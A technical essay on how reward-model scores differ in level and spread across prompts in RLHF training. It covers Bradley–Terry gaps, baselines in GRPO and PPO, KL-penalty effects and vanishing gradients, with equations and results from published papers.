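When all the labels for a pair agree, the loss $\log(1+e^{-g})$ keeps falling as the gap *g* grows. It is 0.020 at a gap of 3.9 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gradient towards a larger gap is proportional to 1 − σ(*g*), which falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.02 at a gap of 3.9, so growth slows down but doesn't stop. The final gap depends on the length of training, the learning rate and any penalty on large values. Zhao makes the same point about direct preference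 optimization, which applies this logistic loss to a language model without a separate reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* includes a penalty on squared scores, which keeps the score of an attempt that wins all its comparisons finite.

The log-odds reading can still hold because a reward model can't easily treat each pair separately. If it trains on thousands of comparisons between similar poems, and the labels conflict, the shared weights produce a modest gap. But a large network that passes over the same data many times can memorize the individual labels, and then even matters of taste get large gaps. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. The gaps in a finished reward model therefore reflect both the log-odds of real agreement and how long training ran.

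### Distances inside the model change the gaps

Two pairs with the same agreement can also get different gaps because of how the network represents them. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the size of the update that one comparison produces. For the final scoring weights *w*, it is

$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

where *d* is the current gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $\|h_c - h_r\|$ is the distance between their internal representations. The first factor is the model's error, which ought to drive learning. The second has nothing to do with error. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound that has the same two factors, under a smoothness assumption.

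The effect on the gap itself is stronger. The gap is $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, so a plain gradient step on *w* changes the gap in proportion to the square of the distance between $h_c$ and $h_r$. If one pair is ten times as far apart as another and the errors are equal, the step on *w* increases its gap by a hundred times as much.

Xie and colleagues compare a safety pair with a coding pair. In the safety pair, one response refuses a harmful query and the other answers it. In the coding pair, the two programs are nearly identical, but one has a logic bug. People have a clear preference in both cases, but the safety responses are far apart and the programs are close together. The pattern held across RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Of its four categories (ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), reasoning had the shortest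 distances and the smallest updates. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates still grew with distance.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They trained two small language models as reward models, each on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Model | Preference data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | All categories, ordinary loss | All categories, NormBT |
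|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Most of the gains are in reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Other categories changed little, and a few got slightly worse. For example, chat accuracy fell from 86.0 to 83.8 with Llama on the Skywork data. Capping the size of updates raised reasoning accuracy by at most 2.6 points in the one setting where Xie and colleagues tried it, so the benefit comes mainly from rebalancing the pairs.

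Xie and colleagues measured updates and ranking accuracy but did not report the spread of scores by category. Weak updates probably also leave small gaps between scores after a single pass through the data, in which case code and reasoning would get smaller gaps than people's agreement warrants. This would counteract the effect predicted by the log-odds formula, which is large gaps for code, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

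### A few very large scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found a related distortion at the other end of the range. After training, the length of *w* was still close to 1, its expected starting value. If that length barely changes, a reward model can widen the gap between two rewards only by moving the responses' representations further apart or aligning their difference more closely with *w*. In their experiments, the average distance between the representations of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily, and so did its variance, with a lengthening tail of pairs very far apart. Hong and colleagues argue that this dispersion is the main reason reward models do badly on prompts and responses unlike their training data.

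They add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \big[r(x_i, y_{i,c}) + r(x_i, y_{i,r})\big]\Big)^2$$

The regularization term is the square of the average score over all responses in a batch *B*. Adding it raised the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models on complex comparisons by more than 5 per cent. A language model trained against the regularized reward model wrote responses 40 per cent shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and its win rate rose by 7 per cent.

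The penalty mostly constrains the overall average score, not the level for each prompt. A batch in which the poems average +5 and the programs average −5 incurs no penalty if it contains equal numbers of each. For random batches, the expected penalty is the square of the overall mean plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the number of pairs in a batch. If that variance is 4 and a batch has 64 pairs, the second term is only about 0.06. The penalty therefore discourages differences in level between prompts only weakly, and even more weakly in larger batches.

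### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

Nearly every pair of responses in a preference dataset is unique, so a reward model can lower its loss without using the prompt, by learning which features preferred responses tend to have. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested one strong reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on data it had been trained on. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and remeasured the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The gaps stayed centered on their original values.

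This seems to contradict the finding of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski that scores drop sharply under a wrong prompt. The two fit together if a wrong prompt lowers both responses' scores by about the same amount. The level then falls while the gap survives. (The two teams tested different reward models, so this is a possible explanation and not a demonstrated one.)

Mao and colleagues write a score as the sum of a prompt-related part and a *prompt-free* part, which depends on the response alone. For each pair of responses, they find the prompt-free gap that makes σ(score gap − prompt-free gap) average one half over plausible prompts, which means no preference on average. They train first on pairs whose prompt-free gap is small, and hold back the pairs that the model could already get right by ignoring the prompt.

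In one experiment, they built a dataset in which people's chosen response was the longer one 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary training quickly produced a large prompt-free gap in favor of longer responses. Their method kept that gap small and raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent. With a standard preference dataset of 300,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 72 to 82 per cent. They acknowledge that a simple sum may not describe every reward model.

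A prompt-free preference can distort both the level and the spread of scores. If a reward model favors length, prompts that call for long responses get a high level, and prompts whose responses vary a lot in length get a wide spread, even when the responses are equally good. This might affect creative requests more than short factual questions, but Mao and colleagues did not compare prompt types.

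### Can training make every prompt's scores alike?

Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) proved in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that under some conditions, reward-model training instead makes the scales identical across prompts, which is also a problem.

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* analyzes prompts for which a person ranks *n* responses from best to worst. The reward model gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and is trained to maximize the sum, over all pairs, of *U*(better score − worse score), where *U* is an increasing function. With *U* = log σ, where σ is the logistic function, this objective is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. If the network is flexible enough to reach the maximum on every prompt, the best set of scores depends only on *U* and *n*, so it is the same for every prompt, and the prompt determines only which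 response gets which score.

The simplest case is *U*(*t*) = *t* with four responses. The six differences add up to

$$3r_1 + r_2 - r_3 - 3r_4$$

which is largest when the top two responses get 1 and the bottom two get 0. A short story prompt and a question about the capital of New Zealand would both get 1, 1, 0, 0. Song and colleagues call this *reward collapse*. They argue that the story prompt ought to have scores all along the range, since stories can be good to many degrees, while the capital question ought to have only high and low ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, evenly distributed scores have a spread of about 0.29, and scores split equally between the two ends have a spread of 0.5. By this reasoning, a good reward model would have different spreads for the two kinds of prompt.

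To test the theory, the researchers used a true reward they could control, the number of words in a response. For each of 8,192 training questions, they made eight responses by cutting answers. The lengths ran fairly evenly from 10 to 80 words for questions labelled open-ended and clustered around 30 and 60 words for questions labelled concrete. With any fixed *U*, the two kinds of question had nearly the same distribution of scores, both in training and on 16 held-out questions. When the researchers chose *U* according to the kind of question, the distributions separated.

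Collapse requires scores to stay within fixed limits, the ranking of each prompt's responses to be free of conflicting labels, and training to continue until the fit is essentially perfect. Ordinary reward models usually have no limits on their scores and are trained on their data only once. Collapse with the log of σ would give every prompt an average score of 0.5, but the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested give prompts very different averages, so they have not collapsed.

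The log-odds formula describes training when labels conflict and the network cannot fit them all, so score gaps differ between prompts according to how much the labels agree. The theorem describes the other end of the same process, where the network fits every label perfectly. Information about agreement is then lost, and the gaps depend on the loss function and the limits on the scores. Song and colleagues mention stopping early as a simple way to avoid this collapse, but consider the stopping point somewhat arbitrary.

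### Scales that people set by hand

Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because a developer chooses the numbers. If a maths answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, as is usual, the level is the fraction of correct answers, which means the same thing on every maths problem. Lambert describes learned scorers that also use this scale, such as *outcome reward models*, which learn from responses labelled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect and predict the probability that a response is correct. Adding a constant to such a model's outputs on one prompt would make its predictions wrong, so the labels fix the level, as ratings do.

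The choice of scale still affects spread. Suppose a coding problem has ten unit tests, and half of a model's programs pass all ten while the other half fail one. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the scores are 1 and 0.9, and the spread is 0.05. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the spread is 0.5, ten times as wide for the same programs. On a harder problem, where half the programs pass seven tests and the other half pass two, the fractional reward has a spread of 0.25, and the pass-or-fail reward has a spread of 0 because every program fails at least one test.

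A run that combines these rewards with scores from a learned reward model also mixes units. On a 0-to-1 scale, a correct maths answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one. If the reward model's score gaps matched the log-odds of agreement, the gap would be 1 point for a preference that 73 per cent of people share and 3.9 points for one that 98 per cent share.

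## When does a difference in average score change what is learned?

A reward model can score responses to one prompt far higher than responses to another without changing what the language model learns from either. The language model doesn't choose its prompts, so when a user asks for a poem, training can only make some poems more likely than others. A bonus that every poem receives favors none of them. The bonus can matter when training compares scores from different prompts, when the responses come from an older version of the model, or when the bonus depends partly on the response.

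### Why a constant cancels

Suppose a reward model adds an amount *c*(*x*) to every score for prompt *x*. The training objective, with its KL penalty, becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[c(x)\big]$$

The last term depends on which prompts the developers picked and not on the model's weights, so the same weights maximize both versions. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves a matching result for a broad family of penalties that includes the KL penalty. The expected gradient doesn't change either, because the constant contributes *c*(*x*) times the expected gradient of the log-probability, which is zero. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

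The best policy under a KL penalty also has an explicit formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the basis of their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Adding *c*(*x*) multiplies the numerator and every term of *Z*(*x*) by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. For example, suppose the starting model writes two poems equally often, their scores are 2 and 6, and *β* is 2. The poems have weights of *e*¹ and *e*³, and the better one gets 88 per cent of the probability. If both scores rise by 4, the weights become *e*³ and *e*⁵, and the better poem still gets 88 per cent.

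Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Preference comparisons do not determine this function, and it does not change which policy is best under the ideal training objective.

When GRPO's group mean is the baseline, a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in every batch, because it raises each score and the mean by the same amount. With other baselines, it cancels only on average.

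### A baseline shared by different prompts

Suppose a batch has two responses to each of two prompts, scoring 9 and 11 on the first prompt and −1 and 1 on the second. The batch mean is 5.

| Prompt | Score | Advantage with the batch mean | Advantage with the prompt's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| First | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | −4 | 1 |

When the baseline is the batch mean, the optimizer raises the probability of both responses to the first prompt and lowers the probability of both responses to the second, including the better of the two.

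To see why this averages out, suppose the model can give only these two responses to the first prompt, and gives each half the time. We can measure its preference for the better one by the logarithm of the odds. Sampling the better response adds half its advantage to this number, and sampling the worse one subtracts half its advantage. With the shared baseline of 5, the better response raises the number by 3 and the worse one lowers it by 2, for an average of +0.5. With a baseline of 10, either response raises it by 0.5. The expected update is the same, but the shared baseline adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. Averaging over 16 samples still leaves a typical error of about 0.63, which is larger than the expected update of 0.5.

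Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, express the cost of a poor baseline *b* for a prompt with level μ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + (b-\mu)^2$$

For the first prompt, the average squared advantage is 1 with the prompt's own mean and 26 with the batch mean. The extra 25 comes entirely from the difference between the two means. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that the prompt's mean reward is the baseline with the least noise. Strictly, the best baseline also depends on how gradient size varies between responses, but this takes a lot of compute to measure, and most methods ignore it.

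A shared baseline has one advantage. If the model writes only a few responses to each prompt, the average of their scores is itself a noisy estimate, and pooling the whole batch gives a steadier number. Zeng and colleagues therefore blend the two means. If *S* is the between-prompt share and *m* the number of responses per prompt, their formula puts a weight of roughly

$$\lambda = \frac{1-S}{1-S+mS}$$

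on the batch mean. For a share of 0.5, which is typical of the reward models in the earlier table, the weight is 0.20 with four responses per prompt and 0.06 with 16. So large differences in level leave little use for the batch mean unless responses are scarce. In maths training with four responses per question, the blend beat the prompt mean alone.

The baseline may affect what is learned as well as how noisy the updates are. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied small problems in which a program repeatedly picks one of a few options. They found that results differed even between baselines that gave the same expected update and the same variance. A low baseline makes nearly every advantage positive, so the program becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 per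 cent of runs settled on the worse option, depending on the step size. A high baseline makes the program less likely to repeat what it just did, so it keeps trying alternatives for longer.

If this carries over to language models, a model would settle early on whatever responses it happened to sample for prompt types that score above the shared baseline, and its responses to low-scoring types would stay varied for longer. Whether it does carry over is very uncertain, because Chung and colleagues' strongest results are for natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps on rarely chosen options, and they prove that the ordinary policy gradient does converge in the two-option problem.

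The limit on how far one batch can move the model also prevents the cancellation. If the optimizer takes several steps on the same batch, the tokens of both responses to the first prompt may reach the limit. Those tokens then stop contributing to the update, and the model may learn little about which response was better.

### Learned baselines, and when they lag

PPO's second network, usually called a *critic*, can learn each prompt's average score from experience. Once it predicts 10 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, the advantages at the start of each response are −1 and +1, the same as when each prompt has its own mean. If the critic still predicts only 7 for the first prompt, the average squared advantage for that prompt is 10, compared with 26 for the batch mean and 1 for a perfect prediction.

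The critic is often wrong at the start of training. Developers may begin with a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that such a copy tends to give lower scores at earlier points in a response, where more of the text is missing. The paper fixes this by training the critic alone, with the language model held fixed, until the critic's predictions fit the rewards. *T1* (2026), which trains a model to work in a computer terminal, also trains the critic for one pass over a set of tasks before the main run. It measures fit by *explained variance*, the fraction of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for.

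Later on, the critic has to keep updating its predictions, because it predicts the current model's average reward, which changes as the model learns. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes this drift and bounds the harm from the critic's error. On a prompt type whose scores rise quickly, a critic that lagged behind would predict too low a reward, so ordinary responses would look better than average. A rare prompt type could have the same problem, because the critic sees few examples of it.

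Such errors in the critic's predictions add only noise if the trainer computes the advantage by subtracting the prediction from the final reward. The critic is then an ordinary baseline, and its errors don't change the expected update, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out. Many runs also use the critic's later predictions as estimates of the final reward, and then its errors can bias the update.

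Critics can also be poor at identifying which steps of a response help. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could identify if a stretch of mathematical reasoning raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 46 per cent during training, about what guessing would achieve. The test covered only changes within a response, so a critic could fail it and still predict the average score for each prompt well. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that methods without a critic often outperform those whose critic fits poorly.

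### Responses from an older model

GRPO's group mean removes the constant whichever model wrote the responses. If another baseline leaves some of the constant in place, the remainder averages out only if the current model wrote them. In practice, a slightly older copy often wrote them, because generating text is slow and developers reuse batches or generate and train in parallel. If μ is the older copy and *c*(*x*) is now the remainder, it contributes

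$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is zero when the two models are identical, but generally not when they differ. The sum on the right is the objective for imitating μ. A positive constant therefore trains the model to copy the older model's responses to that prompt, whether good or bad, and a negative constant trains it to avoid them. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this effect, because the constant changes the expected update.

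In the example with a baseline of 5, the first prompt has an offset of +5 and the second has −5. The negative offset is more dangerous. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that pushing a model away from another model's responses has no natural stopping point and, without safeguards, eventually ruins the model. The effect should be small if the responses come from a copy of the model that is only a few steps older.

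In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) describe two ways to ensure that this kind of training leaves the best policy unchanged once it gets there. One is to reweight each complete response by how much more likely the current model is to write it, but these weights become extremely noisy for long responses. The other is to include a KL penalty in the reward and use a baseline equal to the prompt's own optimal value, β log *Z*(*x*) in the notation above, which rises by exactly *c*(*x*) when the scores do. The mean reward over the prompt's own responses, with the penalty included, meets this condition, while a baseline shared by prompts with different levels generally doesn't.

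Some imitation can be useful. Cao and colleagues show that lowering every prompt's baseline by the same small amount keeps the model close to responses for which it has data, which protects it from overestimating unfamiliar ones. But a developer chooses that amount, whereas nobody chooses a reward model's offsets, which vary from prompt to prompt.

### Filters and thresholds

Developers also use reward models to select training data, for example by keeping only responses that score above a threshold. In the two-prompt example, a threshold of 5 keeps both responses to the first prompt and drops both responses to the second. A model trained on the result would imitate the worse response to the first prompt and learn nothing about the second. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out, adding a constant to one prompt's scores can change what such a filter keeps without changing the ranking of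 any prompt's responses. (The filter may still be right to prefer the first prompt, if its responses really are better.)

A cap on rewards has a similar effect. If a trainer caps scores at 10, the gap between the two responses to the first prompt shrinks from 2 to 1, while the gap for the second prompt stays at 2. The cap has turned a difference in average score into a difference in spread, which subtracting a baseline for each prompt can't undo.

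### When the offset attaches to a format

Wang and colleagues, whose reward model gave tech articles much higher average scores than other formats, argue that an offset like this can teach a language model to write in the wrong format. Their argument starts from the freedom to add *c*(*x*) to a prompt's scores. A reward model reads the prompt and the response as one sequence, so it can't easily learn a term that depends on the prompt alone. If every response to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, the offset can attach to the format of the responses as well as to the request. Wang and colleagues call this *prompt-template bias*, and write the score as

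$$r(x,y) = r'(x,y) + C(x,\bar y)$$

where *r*′ is the score without the bias and $\bar y$ stands for what the prompt's typical responses have in common. The training loss doesn't penalize *C*, because both responses in each comparison have the same format and receive the same bonus. If the responses to a prompt are diverse enough to have nothing in common, only the ordinary prompt offset remains.

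The bias becomes a problem in reinforcement learning, when the language model writes something absent from the reward model's training data, such as an academic paper when the user asked for a short brief. Suppose that, without the bias, the brief would score 1 and the paper 0.5, but the bias adds 5 to academic papers and nothing to briefs. The paper then scores 5.5 and the brief 1. Their mean is 3.25, so even with the prompt's own mean as the baseline, the paper gets an advantage of +2.25 and the brief −2.25. Training makes the paper more likely, and over many such prompts the model drifts towards writing papers whatever the user asked for.

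The argument holds only if the bonus carries over to prompts that asked for a different format. Wang and colleagues' examples are mixed, since the tech article narrowly beat the advertisement on the advertising prompt but came last on the request for a journal entry. They report seeing language models drift towards particular formats in product work, but their benchmark tests don't measure how often a trained model answers in the wrong format.

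Such drift can also have other causes. Annotators may prefer certain formats. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on data with a format bias preferred responses with bold text 89 per cent of the time and responses with lists 92.5 per cent of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) argues that language models can exploit such preferences more easily than they can improve their content. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) attributes a drift towards generic reasoning to prompts whose responses all get similar rewards. On those prompts the reward gives little direction, so the penalties that apply equally to all prompts dominate.

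### Estimating the offset and subtracting it

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second output to the reward model, which they call a bias head. The usual output reads the network's state at the last token of the response and gives the score *r*. The bias head reads the state at the last token of the prompt and gives an estimate *C* of the prompt's average score. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

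$$\eta\,\Big(\big[r(x,y_c) - C\big]^2 + \big[r(x,y_r) - C\big]^2\Big)$$

with η set to 0.05. Reinforcement learning then uses the calibrated reward, *r* − *C*.

Subtracting *C* can't remove the bias that Wang and colleagues describe. The network processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of the prompt contains no information about the response. *C* is therefore the same for every response to a prompt, and subtracting it doesn't change the gap between the scores of the academic paper and the brief. By the results above, it doesn't change the expected gradient or the optimal policy either, although it can reduce noise when the baseline is poor.

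Any change in the ranking must come from the penalty's effect on the reward model during training. The ranking did change on the advertising prompt, where the calibrated model scored the advertisement (−4.19) above the tech article (−5.76). One effect of the penalty is to limit score gaps. When *C* is midway between the two scores, the penalty equals η/2 times the squared gap. The total loss for a pair with a single label is therefore lowest at a gap of about 2.1, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The penalty doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to *r* and *C* leaves the penalty unchanged.

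For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b with PPO against different reward models. The last column of the table shows results with an added correction for the reward model's tendency to score long responses higher. The first five rows give the language model's test results, and the RewardBench rows give the reward model's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Calibration alone | Calibration and length correction |
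|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 29.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.7 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 41.9 | 34.4 | 45.4 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 31.3 | 34.4 | 28.7 |
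| RewardBench, Reasoning | 52.2 | 55.4 | 51.3 |

Calibration alone raised the DROP score by about two points. The MMLU score rose by 0.02, far less than the reported error. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell by almost 16 points, and the language model did slightly worse in conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraints reduce the reward model's accuracy. Adding the length correction recovered most of the loss on chat and gave the best MT-Bench score, but accuracy on safety fell below that of the ordinary reward model. On both Chat Hard and Safety, all three reward models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

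These scores also can't confirm the argument about formats. Wang and colleagues trained the reward models for this comparison on a general set of conversations, not on their dataset of 20 writing formats. Also, none of the tests measures whether the language model writes an advertisement when the user asks for one.

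## When does a difference in spread change what is learned?

Subtracting a baseline removes a difference in level but not a difference in spread. In the lighthouse example, even with each prompt's own mean as the baseline, the optimizer weights each poem four times as heavily as each answer about the planet. More samples don't remove this imbalance, because it is part of the expected update rather than noise. It affects how fast the model learns from each prompt and, if the run has a KL penalty, how far the model eventually moves.

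### A wider spread weakens the KL penalty

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π\* = π_ref e^(r/β)/Z, shows how far the model should move. To derive it, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

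The first term on the right is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the one best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way, while *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus, constraining the probabilities to sum to one.

Now multiply all of a prompt's scores by a factor *a*. The exponent becomes

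$$\frac{a\,r}{\beta} = \frac{r}{\beta/a}$$

so the best policy is the one that the original scores would give with a penalty of β/*a*. Tripling a prompt's scores has the same effect on the best policy as cutting beta to a third for that prompt alone. If two prompts have the same pattern of scores but different spreads, they have different KL penalties in effect, even though the developer set only one beta.

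If the starting model gives two responses to a prompt equally often and beta is 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of σ(gap). The table shows this probability and the KL divergence, in nats, for several gaps.

| Gap between the two scores | Spread at the start | Final probability of the better response | KL divergence from the starting model | Spread²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
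| 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 0.60 | 2 |

Training moves the model about thirty times as far from its starting point on a prompt with a gap of 4 as on one with a gap of 0.4. The developer would have to lower beta to 0.1 for the second prompt to bring it to 98 per cent as well.

The last column is an approximation. When the spread *s* is small compared with beta, the divergence is about *s*²/(2β²), so doubling the spread quadruples the divergence. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) states this quantity as a lower bound for pass-or-fail rewards, using the divergence measured from the starting model to the best policy. It isn't a lower bound when the spread is large. For example, if the model answers correctly half the time and beta is 0.1,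 the formula gives 12.5 nats, but the true value is 4.3.

With only two responses, the distance can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but a language model can write a vast number of responses, so the distance can be larger. If the scores of those responses follow a normal curve, the approximation becomes exact, and the average score rises by *s*/β standard deviations. If β is 1 and the spread is 2 for the lighthouse poems and 0.5 for the answers about the planet, the average poem after training would score at the starting model's 98th percentile, and the average answer at the 69th. The trained model would also be sixteen times as far from the starting model on the poem prompt, at 2 nats against 0.125.

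Large gaps in reward can also change the policy a lot for trivial improvements in the response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two responses that beat a reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the responses' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3 points. With beta at 1, the best policy multiplies the initial ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by ten.

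Unequal penalties are sometimes reasonable. If a wide reward gap means that nearly everyone prefers one response, it makes sense to let the model move further on that prompt. But the gap may also come from an arbitrary choice of units. In a run with a KL penalty and no rescaling, changing the reward for wrong maths answers from 0 to −1, as Chen and colleagues did, would halve the effective beta for maths and leave it unchanged for code.

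### What the formula leaves out

Many runs have no KL penalty. Without one, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring response every time, and stretching the scores doesn't change which response that is. But spread can still affect the speed of learning, and since real runs stop long before they reach the best policy, it can affect what they have learned by then.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, even though all prompts share one set of weights and a change to the model's poems can affect its programs. When an update raises the reward on one prompt and lowers it on another, the prompt with larger score differences has more influence on the total reward. Without a penalty, multiplying a prompt's scores by *a* is the same as counting that prompt *a* times in the objective.

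Interference between prompts can change during training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, compared the gradients of 4,950 pairs of maths prompts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradients were nearly at right angles at first, so a small step on one prompt hardly affected the others, but they overlapped more as training went on.

The route training takes also matters, because two settings with the same ideal optimum can produce different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines a method that periodically replaces the frozen copy in the KL penalty with the current model. If each round reached its best policy, *k* rounds would multiply the starting probabilities by e^(r/β) *k* times, which is the same as one round with β/*k*. In the paper's experiments on summarizing text,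 however, the replacements led the model to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

### Why a narrow spread gives a small gradient

At the first training step, the model is identical to the frozen copy, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The gradient for a prompt then comes entirely from its rewards, so scaling those rewards by *a* multiplies the gradient by exactly *a*.

Prompts also differ in more than the scale of their scores, and for them there is a general limit. Let *V*(*x*) be the average reward on prompt *x* and *s*(*x*) its spread. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

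$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(r - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\big\| \;\le\; s(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

Wang and colleagues use this inequality in *RAGEN-2*. The second factor depends on the model and its responses but not on the rewards. If it stays within fixed limits, a prompt whose spread is close to zero must have a gradient close to zero.

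An earlier result has the same consequence. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that, for rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,s(x)^{2/3}$$

where *L* is the length of the response in tokens and γ(*x*) measures how strongly the weights can affect the network's raw output for each token. For small spreads this limit is looser than the Cauchy–Schwarz one, but it makes the same point. The gradient vanishes even if the average reward is terrible. A model that always writes equally bad poems gets no direction for improvement, because none of its poems is better than the others.

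The result also applies to PPO. Its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates, and the two differ only as the model moves away from the copy that wrote the responses. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update from the whole batch. It can largely undo a change that makes every score ten times smaller, but if only the scores for factual questions are ten times smaller, those questions still contribute little compared with the rest of the batch.

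With pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient can shrink faster than the spread. Ge and colleagues assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer and that the model is log-linear, a simple type in which the weights multiply fixed features of each response. They prove that the gradient is at most a constant times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. This product is the variance of the reward, or the square of the spread. When the model goes from 50 to 99 per cent correct, the spread falls by a factor of five, from 0.5 to 0.1, but the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 25. *Prompt replay* (2026) similarly finds that, when the trainer subtracts only the mean from the rewards, the limit on progress in one step is proportional to the variance and peaks where the model gets half the answers right.

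### Do low-spread prompts really learn slowly?

Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread. In one of these, NarrativeQA, each prompt contains a question about a passage. The untrained model often just continued the text instead of answering, so all its responses were about equally bad.

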